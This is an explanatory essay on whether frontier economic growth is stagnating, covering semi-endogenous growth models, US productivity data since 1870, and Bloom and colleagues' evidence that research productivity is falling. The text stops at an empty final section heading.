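# Slowing frontier growth and falling research productivity as evidence for economic stagnation

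## The question and the growth model behind it

Growth economics studies why incomes rise over decades and centuries, and one of its open questions is whether they will keep rising in the richest countries. Economists call the country or group of countries with the highest technology and income per person the frontier, and usually use the United States to represent it. Poorer countries can grow for a long time by adopting technology that frontier countries already use. Frontier countries have to develop new technology to keep growing, so a lasting slowdown there would eventually reach everyone else.

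Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a pace that *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) describes as relatively stable. Productivity growth has been slower for most of the time since about 1970. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of capital and labour does not explain, which economists commonly use to measure technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that each further percentage gain in technology now takes many times the research it took in the 1930s.

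These facts bear on three possible futures for frontier income per person. Under stagnation, its growth falls well below 1 percent a year and stays there for decades. Under continuation, it stays near its historical 2 percent. Under acceleration, it stays well above 2 percent. The extreme form of acceleration is explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines as growth of world output above 30 percent a year, fast enough to double the world economy in less than three years. Smaller differences in growth also compound. Over 75 years, annual growth of half a percent multiplies income by about 1.5, growth of 2 percent by about 4.4, and growth of 4 percent by about 19.

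Progress has slowed and each step takes more research than before, but whether this implies stagnation also depends on how much research there will be. The growth model used in most of the debate shows why.

### One design, any number of users

The model starts from a difference between ideas and other goods. A million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program written once can run on all of them at the same time. Economists call the computer rival and the program nonrival. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this distinction and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

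Some knowledge is rival, so the argument does not hold for knowledge in general. Romer contrasts the ability to add with a design. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when that person dies. Copying a design costs very little compared with creating it, and the design outlives its creator. A person's skills are therefore limited by their lifespan, while the stock of designs can grow without bound.

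Because ideas are nonrival, doubling every input, including ideas, can more than double output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Now suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and that 20,000 hours would have produced a 30-megabyte drive. Two factories and 200 workers would then produce three times the original storage.

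Income per person depends on the number of machines per worker, because workers have to share machines, but on the total stock of ideas, because all workers can use the same idea at once. In the simplest version of the model, which Jones uses in his 2021 review, people are the only rival input and output per person is proportional to A^σ, where A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output.

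Researchers also use existing ideas to produce new ones. Even when a patent stops a rival from selling a copied widget, other inventors can still read the patent and learn from it. All researchers can draw on the whole stock of ideas at the same time. Growth theories disagree about whether that stock makes the next gain easier or harder to achieve.

### The idea production function

The equation that links research to technology is the idea production function. In the form that Jones uses in 2021, it reads:

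growth of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is a proportional rate, such as 1.5 percent a year. R is research effort, the effective number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues measure it by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This method also gives less weight to less talented recruits, provided they earn less.

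The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers working at the same time add to progress rather than duplicate one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 3/4. Economists have not settled on a value. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their baseline, partly because their wage adjustment already accounts for any drop in average talent as research expands, and they check their results at 3/4. At that value, research productivity still falls, but its annual rate of decline is about a quarter lower.

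The exponent β measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find as the level of technology, A, rises. If β is 0, a given research effort produces the same percentage growth at any level of A. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves that growth. If β is 3, roughly what Jones infers for the whole US economy if λ is 1, each doubling of A cuts that growth to an eighth.

The equation measures proportional growth, so a research team that adds the same absolute amount to technology every year has falling productivity, even if its members are no less inventive. Each addition is a smaller percentage of a larger base, which corresponds to β equal to 1. When β is between zero and 1, researchers make bigger absolute gains than their predecessors did, but not big enough to keep the percentage steady. The absolute gains from a given effort shrink only when β is above 1. The aggregate US estimate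 is 3, so the growing base alone does not explain the result. Still, Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

### From research effort to long-run growth

Suppose that technology grows at a constant rate, g. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well. On the right, R^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of research effort, while A^(−β) falls at β times g. The product of the two stays constant only if the rise and the fall cancel:

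λ × growth of R = β × g

Dividing by β gives the long-run result:

g = λ × growth of R / β

The economy also tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of research rises faster than research effort, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth picks up.

To get from technology to income, recall that output per person moves with A^σ, so it grows at σ times g. One more step closes the model. The share of people who do research can rise for a long time, but it cannot pass 100 percent, so in the end research effort can grow no faster than the population from which researchers come. Putting population growth in place of the growth of R gives:

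growth of income per person = γ × population growth, where γ = λσ/β

The coefficient γ (gamma) is the overall degree of increasing returns. It is higher when ideas matter more to production or when researchers duplicate less of one another's work, and lower when the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster. Theories of this kind, with β above zero, are called semi-endogenous growth theories. Growth comes from deliberate research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

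If a country permanently raises the share of its people who work in research, growth rises for a time and then returns to its old rate, but income stays higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect. With λ at 1 and β at 3, permanently doubling that share eventually makes technology 26 percent more advanced than without the change.

Ideas cross borders, so R in the formula should cover all the countries that push the frontier forward, not a single country. As Jones points out, incomes in Luxembourg and Singapore do not depend only on the ideas of their own researchers, and there is no reason to expect Kenya's income to track its population.

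### The case for β = 0, and the evidence against it

In his own model, Romer instead assumed that the flow of new designs is proportional both to the human capital in research and to the stock of existing designs. Dividing by that stock gives a growth rate that depends only on research effort, which is the idea production function with β = 0. On this view, an engineer today has no more talent or schooling than one a century ago, but accomplishes more by drawing on a hundred years of solved problems. The engineer's productivity rises in proportion to the stock of designs.

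This is fully endogenous growth theory, and its implications are much more optimistic. A constant number of researchers sustains constant exponential growth indefinitely, and a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. The theory differs from the semi-endogenous case in the effect of population size. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, summarised the literature as showing that a larger population in idea-based models generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

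Romer assumed that β = 0 because this simplified the algebra and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that whether opportunities were diminishing was an empirical question that such a theory could not resolve.

Five years later, Jones (1995) tested such models in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. If a permanent rise in some variable permanently raises growth, and that variable has risen a lot, then growth should have risen too, unless something else offset the effect. He first showed that US growth had changed little. An economist in 1929 who extended the trend in US income per person since 1880 would have predicted the 1987 level to within about 5 percent, erring on the high side. Yet the number of US scientists and engineers in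 research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, and in Japan it more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. Meanwhile, TFP growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and drifted down in France and Japan.

With β at zero and λ at 1, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised growth fivefold. US income per person grew by an average of 1.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1987, so its growth rate should have been heading for something like 9 percent. Jones's growth figures are noisy, and his comparison of 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 cannot rule out a rise of nearly two percentage points, but it can rule out a rise of seven.

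The argument also holds if ideas spread between countries, because research rose steeply in all four and pooling them does not remove the problem. An offsetting force is hard to identify, since it would have to drag growth down at an exponential pace to cancel an exponential rise in research. To fix the model, Jones kept Romer's account of firms that do research for profit but dropped the assumption that β is zero, which leads to the semi-endogenous formula above.

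Defenders of fully endogenous growth found a better reply, which supposes that a bigger economy makes more kinds of product and that its researchers spread out among them. The total number of researchers could then rise sharply while the number working on each product stayed flat, and each product would improve at a steady rate, as β = 0 predicts. National totals can't show whether this is happening, so Bloom and colleagues studied individual products and firms, and found research productivity falling there too. They concede that all of the extra research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. But they know of no growth model in which that would happen with a growing population, and it seems a contrived way to save the assumption.

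One objection to semi-endogenous theory is that it merely moves the convenient assumption elsewhere. Steady exponential growth needs something that grows in proportion to itself. Romer's model assumes that ideas do this, while semi-endogenous models assume that population does. Jones replies that the assumption suits population better because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, whereas nothing about ideas requires them to do the same. This is a fair defence of the equation as a description of how populations grow, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep having enough children for the number of researchers to keep rising.

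### Harder ideas and steady growth

If β is above zero, ideas are getting harder to find in the sense that matters for growth, but growth need not fall. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, US research effort has grown by an average of 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. If β is 3 and λ is 1, the long-run formula gives technology growth of 4.3 divided by 3, or about 1.4 percent a year, for as long as research effort keeps growing at that rate. The table shows this path over two doublings of technology, alongside one where research effort stops growing at the start.

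| | Start | After 48 years | After 97 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research effort grows 4.3% a year** | | | |
| Research effort | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Level of technology | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Research productivity | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Technology growth per year | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| **Research effort stays constant** | | | |
| Research effort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of technology | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Research productivity | 1 | about 1/3 | about 1/5 |
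| Technology growth per year | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Both paths have the same β. Growth never slows on the first path, but on the second it drops below 1 percent within about ten years and keeps falling, although technology never stops improving. Yet research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) falls much further on the first path, because more research brings more discoveries, which push technology sooner to levels where the next gain takes more research. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore result from fast-growing research, and does not by itself show that growth is about to fail.

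The 1.4 percent is close to actual US productivity growth, which Bloom and colleagues put at about 1.5 percent on average. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the model, because the estimate of β comes from the same record. The example shows that falling research productivity is evidence that β is above zero, but that a forecast of growth also requires the future growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues compare the situation to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place, and warn that economic growth could slow if the growth of research slows.

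That second number depends on whether people or machines do the research. As long as people do it, research effort cannot outgrow the population indefinitely, and population growth is slowing. If machines can do it, research effort can grow as fast as the supply of machines, so growth could accelerate even with the same β. In a 2014 paper included in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the economist's annotated list of his own work, Jones and John Fernald raised both possibilities. US growth could slow at some point as population growth declines, but it could be higher if artificial intelligence replaces workers to some extent. Davidson likewise finds both stagnation and explosive growth plausible. The three facts therefore favour a slowdown if researchers remain human, but they are compatible with faster growth than the frontier has ever seen if machines take over enough of the work.

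## Two percent growth since 1870 and the slowdown after 1970

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) measures US gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, using official accounts from 1929 onwards and estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for earlier years. In 2009 dollars, GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly a 17-fold increase.

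On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. A line with a slope of 2 percent a year closely fits US GDP per person. Growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. The one obvious dip is the Great Depression, when GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, but it was passing its old peak by 1939. War production then raised it well above the line, and it dropped back after 1945.

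Constant growth fits US data less closely than a logarithmic chart suggests, because the scale makes recent errors look small. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) fitted a constant-growth curve to 130 years of US data, and by the end the curve was off by about $8,000, or 13 percent of actual income. A quadratic curve, on which percentage growth eventually declines, fitted slightly better.

Income has also fallen below the long-run trend recently, as GDP per person grew by about 1.2 percent a year between 2007 and 2025. That left it roughly 13 percent below where 2 percent growth would have taken it. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Longer-Run Trends and the U.S. Economy* (2023), the 150-year average obscures a fall in long-run growth. A larger gap in the 1930s closed completely within about a decade, but the present one has lasted for eighteen years.

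Outside the United States the line is much less straight, as Davidson points out for England and Western Europe. Maddison's own figures, from *The World Economy* (2001), show the difference in annual growth of GDP per person:

| | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 | 1973–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Western Europe | 1.3% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

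Two wars and the Depression held Western Europe back, and it then grew at 4 percent while it rebuilt and adopted technology that American firms already used. Only the United States therefore has the steady record, and economists chose it as the frontier knowing that it came out ahead. Maddison originally estimated that the United States overtook Britain in the early twentieth century, but later research described in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* puts it ahead already in the decades after 1870. If Britain led until about 1900, frontier growth in those years was closer to 1 percent than 2.

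### Productivity by period

Productivity is a better guide to technology than income per person, which also depends on how many people work and for how long. Economists measure productivity as output per hour of work, or as total factor productivity (TFP), which also takes out the contribution of capital. US productivity grew fastest in the half-century from 1920 to 1970, when output per hour rose 2.8 percent a year and TFP rose 1.9 percent, according to Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). TFP growth then fell to about 0.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1994, rose to 1.0 percent over the next decade, and fell to 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014.

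Jones divides the period since 1948 into shorter intervals for US private business. His TFP figures are higher than Gordon's because he credits technology with the investment it brings about.

| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
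| 2007–2013 | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The burst around 2000 coincided with the spread of computers and the internet. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls it the only one since the 1970s. After it faded, output per hour grew by only about 1.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2019. By the conventional measure used in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023), TFP in private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022. The slowdown began several years before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis cannot fully explain it.

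The slowdown after 1973 came entirely from slower TFP growth. Capital added more to growth than before, and changes in the workforce, such as more schooling, still added 0.3 percentage points a year.

### Four explanations

Gordon argues that growth slowed because the great inventions ran out. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern chemistry transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970. Many of those changes, such as moving from horses to jet aircraft or piping clean water into homes, can happen only once in a country. Computers changed communication and entertainment a great deal but food, housing and transport much less, which Gordon thinks is why the burst of growth they produced was short.

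The timing fits this account if inventions take decades to have their full effect. Electric motors and petrol engines date from the late nineteenth century, but much of their effect came between the late 1920s and 1950, as engineers added follow-on inventions such as better piston aircraft. A weakness of the account is that exhaustion is hard to forecast, even if it is easy to diagnose after a slow period, because past inventions put no limit on future ones. The think-tank essay *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (ITIF, 2025) also blames exhausted technologies, but treats exhaustion as one phase of a long wave that the next broad technology can restart.

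Tyler Cowen similarly argues in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up its easy sources of growth, such as cheap land, the technologies of the industrial age, and large numbers of bright children with little schooling. He expects the plateau to end when new technologies mature. Data up to 2019 can't settle his disagreement with Gordon, because both expect slow growth after 1973 and differ over what follows. The burst of growth around 2000 gives Cowen's view some support, but it ended early, as Gordon would predict.

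Cowen's point about schooling is easier to check. Average schooling in the US workforce rose by just under a year per decade during the twentieth century, and recent cohorts have added very little. But the workforce's contribution to growth in output per hour did not fall after 1973, and it rose to 0.5 percentage points between 2007 and 2013. Smaller gains in schooling may well slow growth in future, but they do not explain either slowdown so far.

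Dietrich Vollrath argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that slower growth is largely a result of success. Richer families have fewer children, so the population ages and a smaller share of it works. Richer consumers also spend more on services such as health care and education, where productivity is harder to raise. He estimates that growth in income per person fell by about 1.25 percentage points after 2000. He attributes about 0.8 points of that to slower growth in human capital, which in his accounting includes the number of workers and their hours, and about 0.2 to the move to services.

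This accounts for much of the fall in income growth but less of the fall in productivity growth. Having fewer workers per person cannot directly reduce output per hour. The move to services is also unlikely to be the main problem, because productivity growth slowed within manufacturing too. Jones found that TFP growth in US manufacturing fell from 1.6 percent a year before 2003 to 0.4 percent afterwards, a steeper drop than in business as a whole, with essentially no growth after 2005.

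Statisticians also measure manufacturing better than any other part of the economy, so those figures count against the fourth explanation, that growth never slowed and the statistics miss it. People who favor this explanation usually point to free online services, which add little to GDP however much people value them. Statisticians do miss a good deal of growth. Aghion and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, estimate that US figures understate growth by roughly half a percentage point a year, because price indexes don't properly account for cases where a new producer's better product replaces an old one.

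An error of constant size, though, lowers measured growth in every period, so it cannot produce a slowdown. To explain the slowdown, the error must have grown by about as much as measured productivity growth fell. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that correcting the figures for computer hardware raises growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, because the United States later made less of its own hardware. Their corrections make the slowdown slightly larger.

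In 2017, Chad Syverson tested whether unmeasured gains from digital technology could explain the slowdown after 2004. He calculated that annual US output would have been about $3 trillion higher by the mid-2010s if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. The largest published estimate he found of what people gain from internet technologies was less than a third of that amount. He also found slowdowns in dozens of countries, and their size was unrelated to how heavily a country used or produced digital technology. Mismeasurement is real, but it does not explain most of the slowdown after 2004. Official figures may even understate the slowdown after 1970, since Gordon argues that they missed much of the value of earlier inventions such as electric light, cars and antibiotics.

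### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon found that US total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by a roughly constant amount each year since 1947. With TFP in 1947 set to 1, the annual gain is about 0.0245, which is 2.45 percent of the 1947 level but a shrinking percentage of the current level. Economists speak of a slowdown because they expect TFP to grow by a constant percentage, so Philippon questions whether there was a US slowdown to explain.

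| Year | Level of TFP | Gain that year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 0.0245 | 2.5% |
| 1967 | 1.49 | 0.0245 | 1.6% |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 0.0245 | 1.2% |
| 2007 | 2.47 | 0.0245 | 1.0% |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.0245 | 0.9% |

The yearly gain does not change in 1973 or 2004, but the growth rate falls by almost two thirds. Actual TFP fluctuates around this path, so the burst of growth around 2000 counts as a temporary deviation.

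To test the idea, Philippon fitted a constant-percentage trend and a straight line to data for 1947–1983 and used them to predict 1984–2019. The constant-percentage trend predicted values that were much too high, while the straight line stayed close to the data. He then made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and the straight line did better in every country.

Local causes seem to matter as well as the supply of inventions, which Gordon emphasizes. If rich countries had all used up the same stock of inventions, their yearly gains should have shrunk together. But between 1947–1990 and 1991–2019, the average gain fell by more than half in the euro area and Japan, held steady in Denmark, and rose slightly in the United States and Sweden. The end of catch-up explains some of the European and Japanese decline, but Philippon finds that it does not explain all of it.

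Additive growth is less gloomy for incomes than for TFP, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. Output per hour then rises by larger amounts each year, even as its percentage growth falls towards zero. With population held constant, his additive forecast is that US output will rise by 59 percent from 2020 to 2060, or about 1.2 percent a year, whereas the constant-percentage forecast is that it will double. If his figures are extended further, the economy would stagnate very slowly, since growth of income per person would slip below 1 percent around 2060 and would not fall to half a percent until after 2200.

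*Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, compared how probable each model makes the US data since 1954. At first, the data were 50 times as probable under the additive model. But percentage growth has also become less volatile over the decades, which the additive model captures automatically. Once both models allowed for falling volatility, the ratio fell to about 1.6, enough to raise someone's confidence in additive growth from 50 percent to 61 percent.

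A later paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), answers part of this criticism. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not the Charles Jones cited above.) It gave the additive model a starting probability of only 10 percent and updated it based on the accuracy of ten-year forecasts. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 the probability was close to 1, and it stayed there when both models allowed for changes in volatility. In a simpler comparison that ignores volatility, the additive model's average squared error was less than half the other model's.

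Forecasts made in consecutive years overlap, so this long run of successes contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Philippon also concedes that he could not reject models in which growth is between linear and exponential. His paper makes a good case against projecting a constant percentage growth rate for TFP, but a weaker case that TFP grows in an exactly straight line. Part of the past gain came from rising education, and he accepts that growth could be lower if that rise is not repeated.

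Constant gains still imply a β above 1, because producing them has taken more and more researchers. Philippon does not claim to have solved the puzzle of falling research productivity.

His straight line occasionally breaks and becomes steeper. British data suggest that the yearly gain rose from zero around 1650 and roughly quadrupled around 1830, and in US data it more than tripled around 1930. He links the later breaks to broad technologies, especially electricity. The additive model predicts that the growth rate will fall slowly between breaks, but it cannot predict the timing or size of the next one.

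### What a steady record can show

Steam engines, electricity, tractors and semiconductors all automated work on a large scale, but Jones observes that none of them lifted US income growth above its 2 percent path in the past 150 years. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will raise long-run growth merely because it is impressive and widely useful.

Syverson (2026) writes that earlier technologies as broad as AI made productivity grow faster. This is compatible with steady long-run growth since 1870 because the accelerations were temporary. Computing raised growth in output per hour by more than a percentage point for about a decade, which barely shows on a chart of income since 1870. Electricity's effect lasted longer, but the Depression and the war obscure it in the income data. A similar effect from AI would matter a great deal to people living through it without changing the long-run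 trend.

The steady trend also doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without the new technologies. Jones suggests that a major invention every few decades may have kept growth from falling. If so, each invention added a lot to growth as older sources faded, and AI could likewise keep growth near 2 percent for some more decades.

The record contains only a few such technologies, and none could take over most research work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, despite the stability he has spent years documenting.

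It is also a short record. In the United States itself, according to *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth*, income per person grew by only about 1.1 percent a year between 1790 and 1820. Maddison's estimates for Western Europe and the United States together, which Jones tabulates, reach back much further:

| Period | Growth of income per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03% |
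| 1000–1500 | 0.12% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15% |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24% |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94% |

An economist in 1800 who projected the previous three centuries forward would have missed the largest change in living standards in history. Growth in world output, which includes population growth, has also accelerated over a longer span. In the data that Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. A simple curve through those figures reaches infinite output in 2047. Davidson does not take that literally, but he concludes that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration. He gives the recent record more weight for the near future, because its data are better, and the longer record more weight for distant dates.

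The early figures are rough guesses. Growth at the frontier stopped accelerating in the late nineteenth century, and anyone forecasting a new acceleration has to address the reasons. Philippon makes a cruder estimate without considering causes. He puts the chance of a new break at 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which implies a 31 to 53 percent chance over the next 75 years. His estimate is based on three breaks in almost four centuries and doesn't account for what AI can do.

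## Measurements of research productivity

Income and productivity series show how fast technology has advanced, but not how much research the advance took. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity, the growth of technology per unit of research effort, for the whole US economy and for particular products, diseases and firms. They circulated a working paper in 2017 and published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Their null hypothesis is that research productivity stays constant, as it would if β were zero, so that growth rises and falls with research effort.

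### The economy as a whole

Bloom and colleagues measure growth as average TFP growth in each decade. They measure research effort by dividing US investment in intellectual property products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Intellectual property products, a category in the national accounts, are mostly research and development (R&D) but also include software, books, music and films.

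From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, and research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, fell 41-fold. Most of the fall follows directly from the rise in effort. If TFP growth had held steady, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8 (41/23).

Research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold even if the slowdown described in the previous section were just a statistical error. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because research effort rose.

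How effort is measured matters much more. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they would overstate the decline if early statistics missed research that later ones captured. Jones suspects that the statistics still miss much, such as the work of starting a firm, though a constant undercount would not affect the trend. As a check, *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) compares their spending series with a headcount of US researchers and finds that the two rose very similarly.

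A 41-fold fall in research productivity over about 73 years is a decline of 5.1 percent a year, or a halving roughly every 14 years. To hold growth constant, the United States would have had to double its research effort equally often, but it did so only about every 16 years, and growth slowed.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Case studies can match a kind of progress more closely to the research behind it. The table gives the main results. The crop figures include only research on seeds, and the disease figures measure research effort by clinical trials.

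| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
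| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treated this growth as constant and added up the research of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they counted only a share of research, based on how many of the company's patents concerned semiconductors. They found that a doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and they kept this figure in the published version. Other reasonable ways of choosing and weighting the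 firms give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold.

A recheck of these data on the blog Nintil raised the possibility that Intel, by far the biggest spender, was driving the result because it might have become worse at research while the task stayed equally hard. AMD, a smaller rival, had recently improved its processors' benchmark scores about sixfold, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel. The recheck therefore counted only the equipment makers and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Their research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. That is more than 10 percent a year, faster than the 6.8 percent that Bloom and colleagues found over their longer period, so Intel's troubles cannot explain the result.

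Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. The measured fall in research productivity depends heavily on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues include research on pesticides and other crop protection, effort on corn rises only 5-fold instead of 23-fold, and research productivity falls 12-fold instead of 52-fold. With that research included, research productivity for cotton rises slightly, the only such exception in their main results. Yields also depend on weather and farming practice, which Bloom and colleagues tried to account for by smoothing the data. The OECD reports that broader measures of US farm technology slowed as well, and that a changing climate or more pests cannot easily explain the slowdown.

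In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life saved. They multiplied the share of deaths that a disease causes by the average number of years its victims lose and by the percentage fall in its death rate. In 1985, each publication reporting a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, this had fallen to just over one year.

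The medical evidence is weaker than the evidence on chips because a count of papers or trials only roughly measures research effort. If scientists began to publish more papers from the same amount of work, research productivity would seem to fall. When all publications are counted as effort, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of only 1.2, and with λ at 3/4 it rose slightly. Research productivity for cancer also rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Research productivity for new drugs partly recovered, from an 11-fold decline by 2007 to a 5-fold decline by 2014.

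The firm data cover companies listed on US stock markets that reported research spending after 1980. Bloom and colleagues used sales growth as a sign of new ideas, and repeated the analysis with stock-market value, number of employees and sales per worker. Across these measures, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year on average. It rose in 12 percent of the 469 firms with sales data for three decades.

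Sales growth is a noisy measure of new ideas, and firms often grow fast when young and slowly when mature, even if research has not become harder. The baseline sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Including them, while treating very fast and very slow growth alike, reduces the three-decade fall from 9-fold to 6-fold. For the published version, Bloom and colleagues added government records of about 1,300 manufacturers, which cover private as well as listed firms and include direct counts of scientists. The conclusion did not change.

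### From falling productivity to β

The estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology advances. Economy-wide TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is slightly above 3. For chips, research productivity fell by 7 percent a year while technology advanced by 35 percent, so β is 0.2.

| | Technology growth per year | Change in research productivity per year | β |
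|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Listed firms, by sales | 10% | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1.5% | about −5% | about 3 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1.4% | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1.2% | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seed research | 0.9% | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Corn, seed research | 1.4% | −9.9% | 7.2 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest β. Companies expanded chip research so quickly that the technology went through more than twenty doublings, and each doubling made the next only a little harder. Bloom and colleagues think companies kept spending because computing is useful almost everywhere and demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify it.

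Part of the spread comes from the choice of units. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows by about 17.5 percent a year instead of 35, and β becomes 0.4 with no change in the research itself. But units explain only a small part of the gap between chips and the rest of the economy. When Bloom and colleagues measured the output of chip research by the industry's TFP growth, β was still only about 0.3.

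The values for corn and soybeans are probably high partly because the measure of research is narrow. They fall to 4.5 and 3.8 when it includes crop protection. For US agriculture as a whole, with TFP as the measure of progress, the values in the online appendix range from 1.5 to 2.8, depending on the wage adjustment and whether foreign research is counted.

The wage adjustment matters less. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less talented, so average pay may understate the cost of hiring a researcher of constant ability. Bloom and colleagues checked this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth and, separately, by using GDP per person instead of wages. The estimate for the economy fell to between 2.5 and 2.6, while the estimate for chips stayed at 0.2.

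A bigger uncertainty is λ, the allowance for duplicated research. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. A β of 3 with λ at 1 fits the same trends as a β of 1.5 with λ at 1/2. In the second case, more research is duplicated and research gets harder more slowly, but the long-run growth rate is the same.

The methodological survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier estimates. One found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research, which suggests that λ is well below 1. The other found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which would put β above zero but probably well below 3. Many of the underlying studies count patents instead of productivity, so the results are not directly comparable. The survey also warns that such estimates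 can be highly uncertain, because good data are scarce and research inputs and outputs tend to rise together.

The whole-economy figure of 3 is therefore best read as a ratio of research growth to technology growth that fits the past century in the United States. The ratio varies between technologies, which affects projections. In Jones's calculations, half of any growth above the long-run rate disappears within about a decade if β is 3, but this can take a century or two if β is 0.2.

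### Could new products absorb the extra researchers?

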